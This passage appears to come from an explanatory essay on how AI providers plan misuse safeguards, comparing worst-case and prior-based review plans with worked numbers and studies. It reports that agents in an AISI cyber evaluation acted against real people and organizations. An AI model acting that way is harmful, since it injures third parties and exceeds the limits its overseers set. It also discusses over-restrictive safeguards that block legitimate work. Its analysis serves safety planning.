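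Caution also causes delay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. A delay can increase risk if defenders would have used the model to fix flaws sooner. The company also expected the safeguards at launch to create "more friction than we ultimately intend", and warned that they could interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

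Tests can be dangerous too, so they need more of the protections used in a deployment as they come closer to the worst case. To imitate a real attacker, AISI gave AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work only after tightening internet controls and adding real-time monitoring.

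Critics also question how much these tests reveal about harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-team exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears and seldom test whether someone could act on it, or whether a web search would have been just as useful. A provider could therefore spend heavily on blocking answers that barely help an attacker.

The objection applies only partly to the gpt-oss study, which compared the model with other models already available. But Wallace and colleagues did not measure what people could do in a laboratory with the model's help, and most of their biology tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones.

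Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, goes further and argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. In this view, safeguards on hosted models work modestly well, but sophisticated users can switch to open models, so society should concentrate on limiting the damage from misuse. If this is right, a provider that makes its model harder for ordinary users to use in order to stop an elite attacker may achieve very little, because the attacker can use an open model instead.

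AISI accepts much of this but still sees a reason to build strong safeguards. Such safeguards can delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives society time to prepare. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Its value depends on how people use it. Four to seven months could be enough to repair a lot of software, but it is very little time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

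### The price of pessimism

*The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024), a study from Drexel University, provides experimental evidence that preparing for the worst case can backfire. In the study, software agents were trained to protect a simulated network of 50 computers from ransomware. The attacker, also a learning agent, won by taking control of more than 80 per cent of the machines. The defender could scan machines, make them harder to attack or restore them to a clean state, and most of these actions carried a penalty. Some alarms were false, so the defender could waste effort on machines nobody had attacked.

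The researchers trained one defender against an attacker who could see only the machines he controlled and their neighbours, and another against a worst-case attacker who could see everything the defender saw. They then tested both defenders in 500 simulated rounds against each kind of attacker. The defender trained for the worst case did worse on average. It chose to restore machines, the most heavily penalised action, 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the other defender.

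Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating what an attacker knows leads to overreaction and unnecessary costs. Similarly, in the two-domain example, if all attackers are fraudsters, the provider loses 1.86 more per attack under the maximin plan than under the fraudster plan.

But the Drexel result partly reflects how the agents learned. The pessimistic defender settled into limiting its losses and stopped searching for ways to defeat the attacker. Training it for longer made its results worse. By definition, a maximin plan has the best possible worst-case result, so if the other defender did better even against the fully informed attacker, the pessimistic one had not found such a plan. Each defender also did relatively better in the setting it had trained for.

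The choice of measure also matters, because Galinkin and colleagues compared average scores, whereas a worst-case plan gives up some average performance to avoid the worst results. Even so, a security team that trains a defensive agent will face the same difficulties with learning. The study is a good reason to test such an agent against weaker attackers before relying on it, but it gives little reason to reject maximin plans that can be calculated exactly.

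Another argument for less pessimism is that most real attackers are unlike the expert in a worst-case threat model. The cases providers publish include many romance scams and other old crimes that AI has made easier. Several attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report got access with stolen keys, which takes far less ingenuity than inventing a new jailbreak. Galinkin and colleagues also consider an attacker with little knowledge of the network the most realistic.

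Published cases probably make attacks look simpler than they are, because careless attackers are easier to catch. Even if most attacks are simple, they may not do most of the harm. If 999 simple attacks each do 1 unit of damage and one other attack does 10,000, that one attack accounts for 91 per cent of the total. Attackers who use simple methods today may also adopt more sophisticated ones, since AI agents can now carry out work that used to require a skilled team.

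### When each approach makes sense

The severity of the worst attack has the largest effect on the choice. Suppose an unreviewed intrusion costs the provider H instead of 10, while everything else in the example stays the same. The fraudster plan still reviews intrusion a quarter of the time, because it ignores the provider's losses. The maximin plan does better than the fraudster plan if the share of intruders is above

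4 / (H + 4).

| Loss from an unreviewed intrusion | Share of intruders above which maximin does better | Fraudsters in a row needed to rule out that share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.6% | 9 |
| 100 | 3.8% | 77 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 751 |

The last column shows how many attackers the provider would have to sample at random, finding only fraudsters, to be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below the threshold. At a loss of 10, a small investigation could justify the fraudster plan. At a loss of 1,000, the provider would need a sample of 751 attackers, all of them fraudsters. In practice, nobody can draw a random sample of attackers. The provider needs better data to rely safely on a prior when the possible harm is greater.

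The total loss from a mistake depends on whether the harm is reversible. If the provider uses the fraudster plan against intruders, it loses 5 more per attack than necessary. If it notices after ten attacks and changes the plan, it has lost an extra 50. That loss may be acceptable as a way to learn who its attackers are, but not if the first successful attack could start an epidemic. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, so a worst-case test makes more sense before a weight release than for a filter that the provider can adjust the next day.

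A Bayesian plan, which uses a prior over attacker types, is a better choice when there is good data on attacks. For fraud and spam, a provider may see enough cases to estimate what attackers do and update that estimate as their behaviour changes. For biological weapons, it may have only a handful of ambiguous cases and no confirmed attack. Kaur makes a similar distinction between common harms, for which existing test sets can be large enough, and rare catastrophic ones, for which they are several orders of magnitude too small.

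Data on past attacks loses its value when attackers adapt faster than the provider can update its estimates. If the share of intruders among users changes over a year and the provider reviews its plan every month, a prior estimate of that share can remain useful. But a universal jailbreak can spread in days, and an estimate based on last month's attacks then no longer describes the current users. The provider is safer with a plan that does not depend on that share, at least until it has fixed the weakness.

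The best reason to avoid worst-case planning is that over-protection would do a lot of harm. In the two-domain example, it only takes up reviewers' time that they could have spent on more likely attacks. In a real deployment, the safeguards also obstruct researchers and security workers. A strict filter on instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen affects few people, but an equally strict filter on computer code would make the system useless for much of its legitimate work.

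### Mixed rules

A provider can limit its worst-case loss and still use its best estimates of which attacks are likely. It first sets a cap on the expected loss from any attack in the threat model. Among the plans that stay within the cap, it then chooses the one with the lowest expected loss under its prior.

Suppose the provider believes that 10 per cent of its attackers are intruders. Its expected loss is 3.6 − 2.6c for c between 0.25 and 0.75, so it would like to review as much fraud as it can. It loses 10c to an attack on intrusion, so capping that loss at K limits c to at most K/10.

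| Cap on worst-case loss | Coverage of fraud | Coverage of intrusion | Expected loss if 10% are intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (worst case 7.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.56 |
| 2.86 (maximin) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 2.86 |

Lowering the cap by 1 adds 0.26 to the expected loss. The provider can compare that increase with how much the cap would reduce the loss if the prior is wrong. If intruders really make up 40 per cent of attackers, the expected loss is 3.04 with a cap of 4 and 3.6 without a cap. A cap is also easy to put into practice. In this case, the provider tells the review team to spend at least 60 per cent of its time on intrusion.

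No plan can meet a cap below 2.86 with one review team, so a provider that considers 2.86 unacceptable must add reviewers or restrict what the model can do. The cap also holds only if the threat model's assumptions hold. If the day's assignment leaks, for example, the plan with a cap of 4 loses 6.4.

Another kind of mixed rule weights the prior by how far the provider trusts it. Galinkin and colleagues use a version of this by Daniel Ellsberg to model how an attacker chooses under uncertainty, which combines his usual estimate with the best and worst cases. A cautious defender could use a simpler form and minimize

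γ × (expected loss under the prior) + (1 − γ) × (worst-case loss),

where γ is its confidence in the prior, from 0 to 1. With a prior of 10 per cent intruders, the provider should use the fraudster plan if γ is above about 0.79 and the maximin plan if it is below. It never chooses anything in between, because both losses change in a straight line with c. A small change in confidence can therefore reverse the plan, and few people could say whether their confidence in an estimate is 0.78 or 0.80. The cap avoids that jump and asks a question that is easier to answer, namely how large a loss the provider could tolerate.

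OpenAI's arrangements for Astra resemble a cap on what anyone can get, with a prior about each user applied below it. Its policies block the highest-risk help for everyone, including approved users. For other requests, the response depends on what OpenAI believes about the user. Accounts it considers risky get a stricter version of the model, which refuses many requests that the model would normally allow, while approved researchers and defenders get a more permissive version. The cap makes a mistaken judgement about a user matter less, because someone with a stolen approved account still has to defeat the safeguards against the most dangerous requests.
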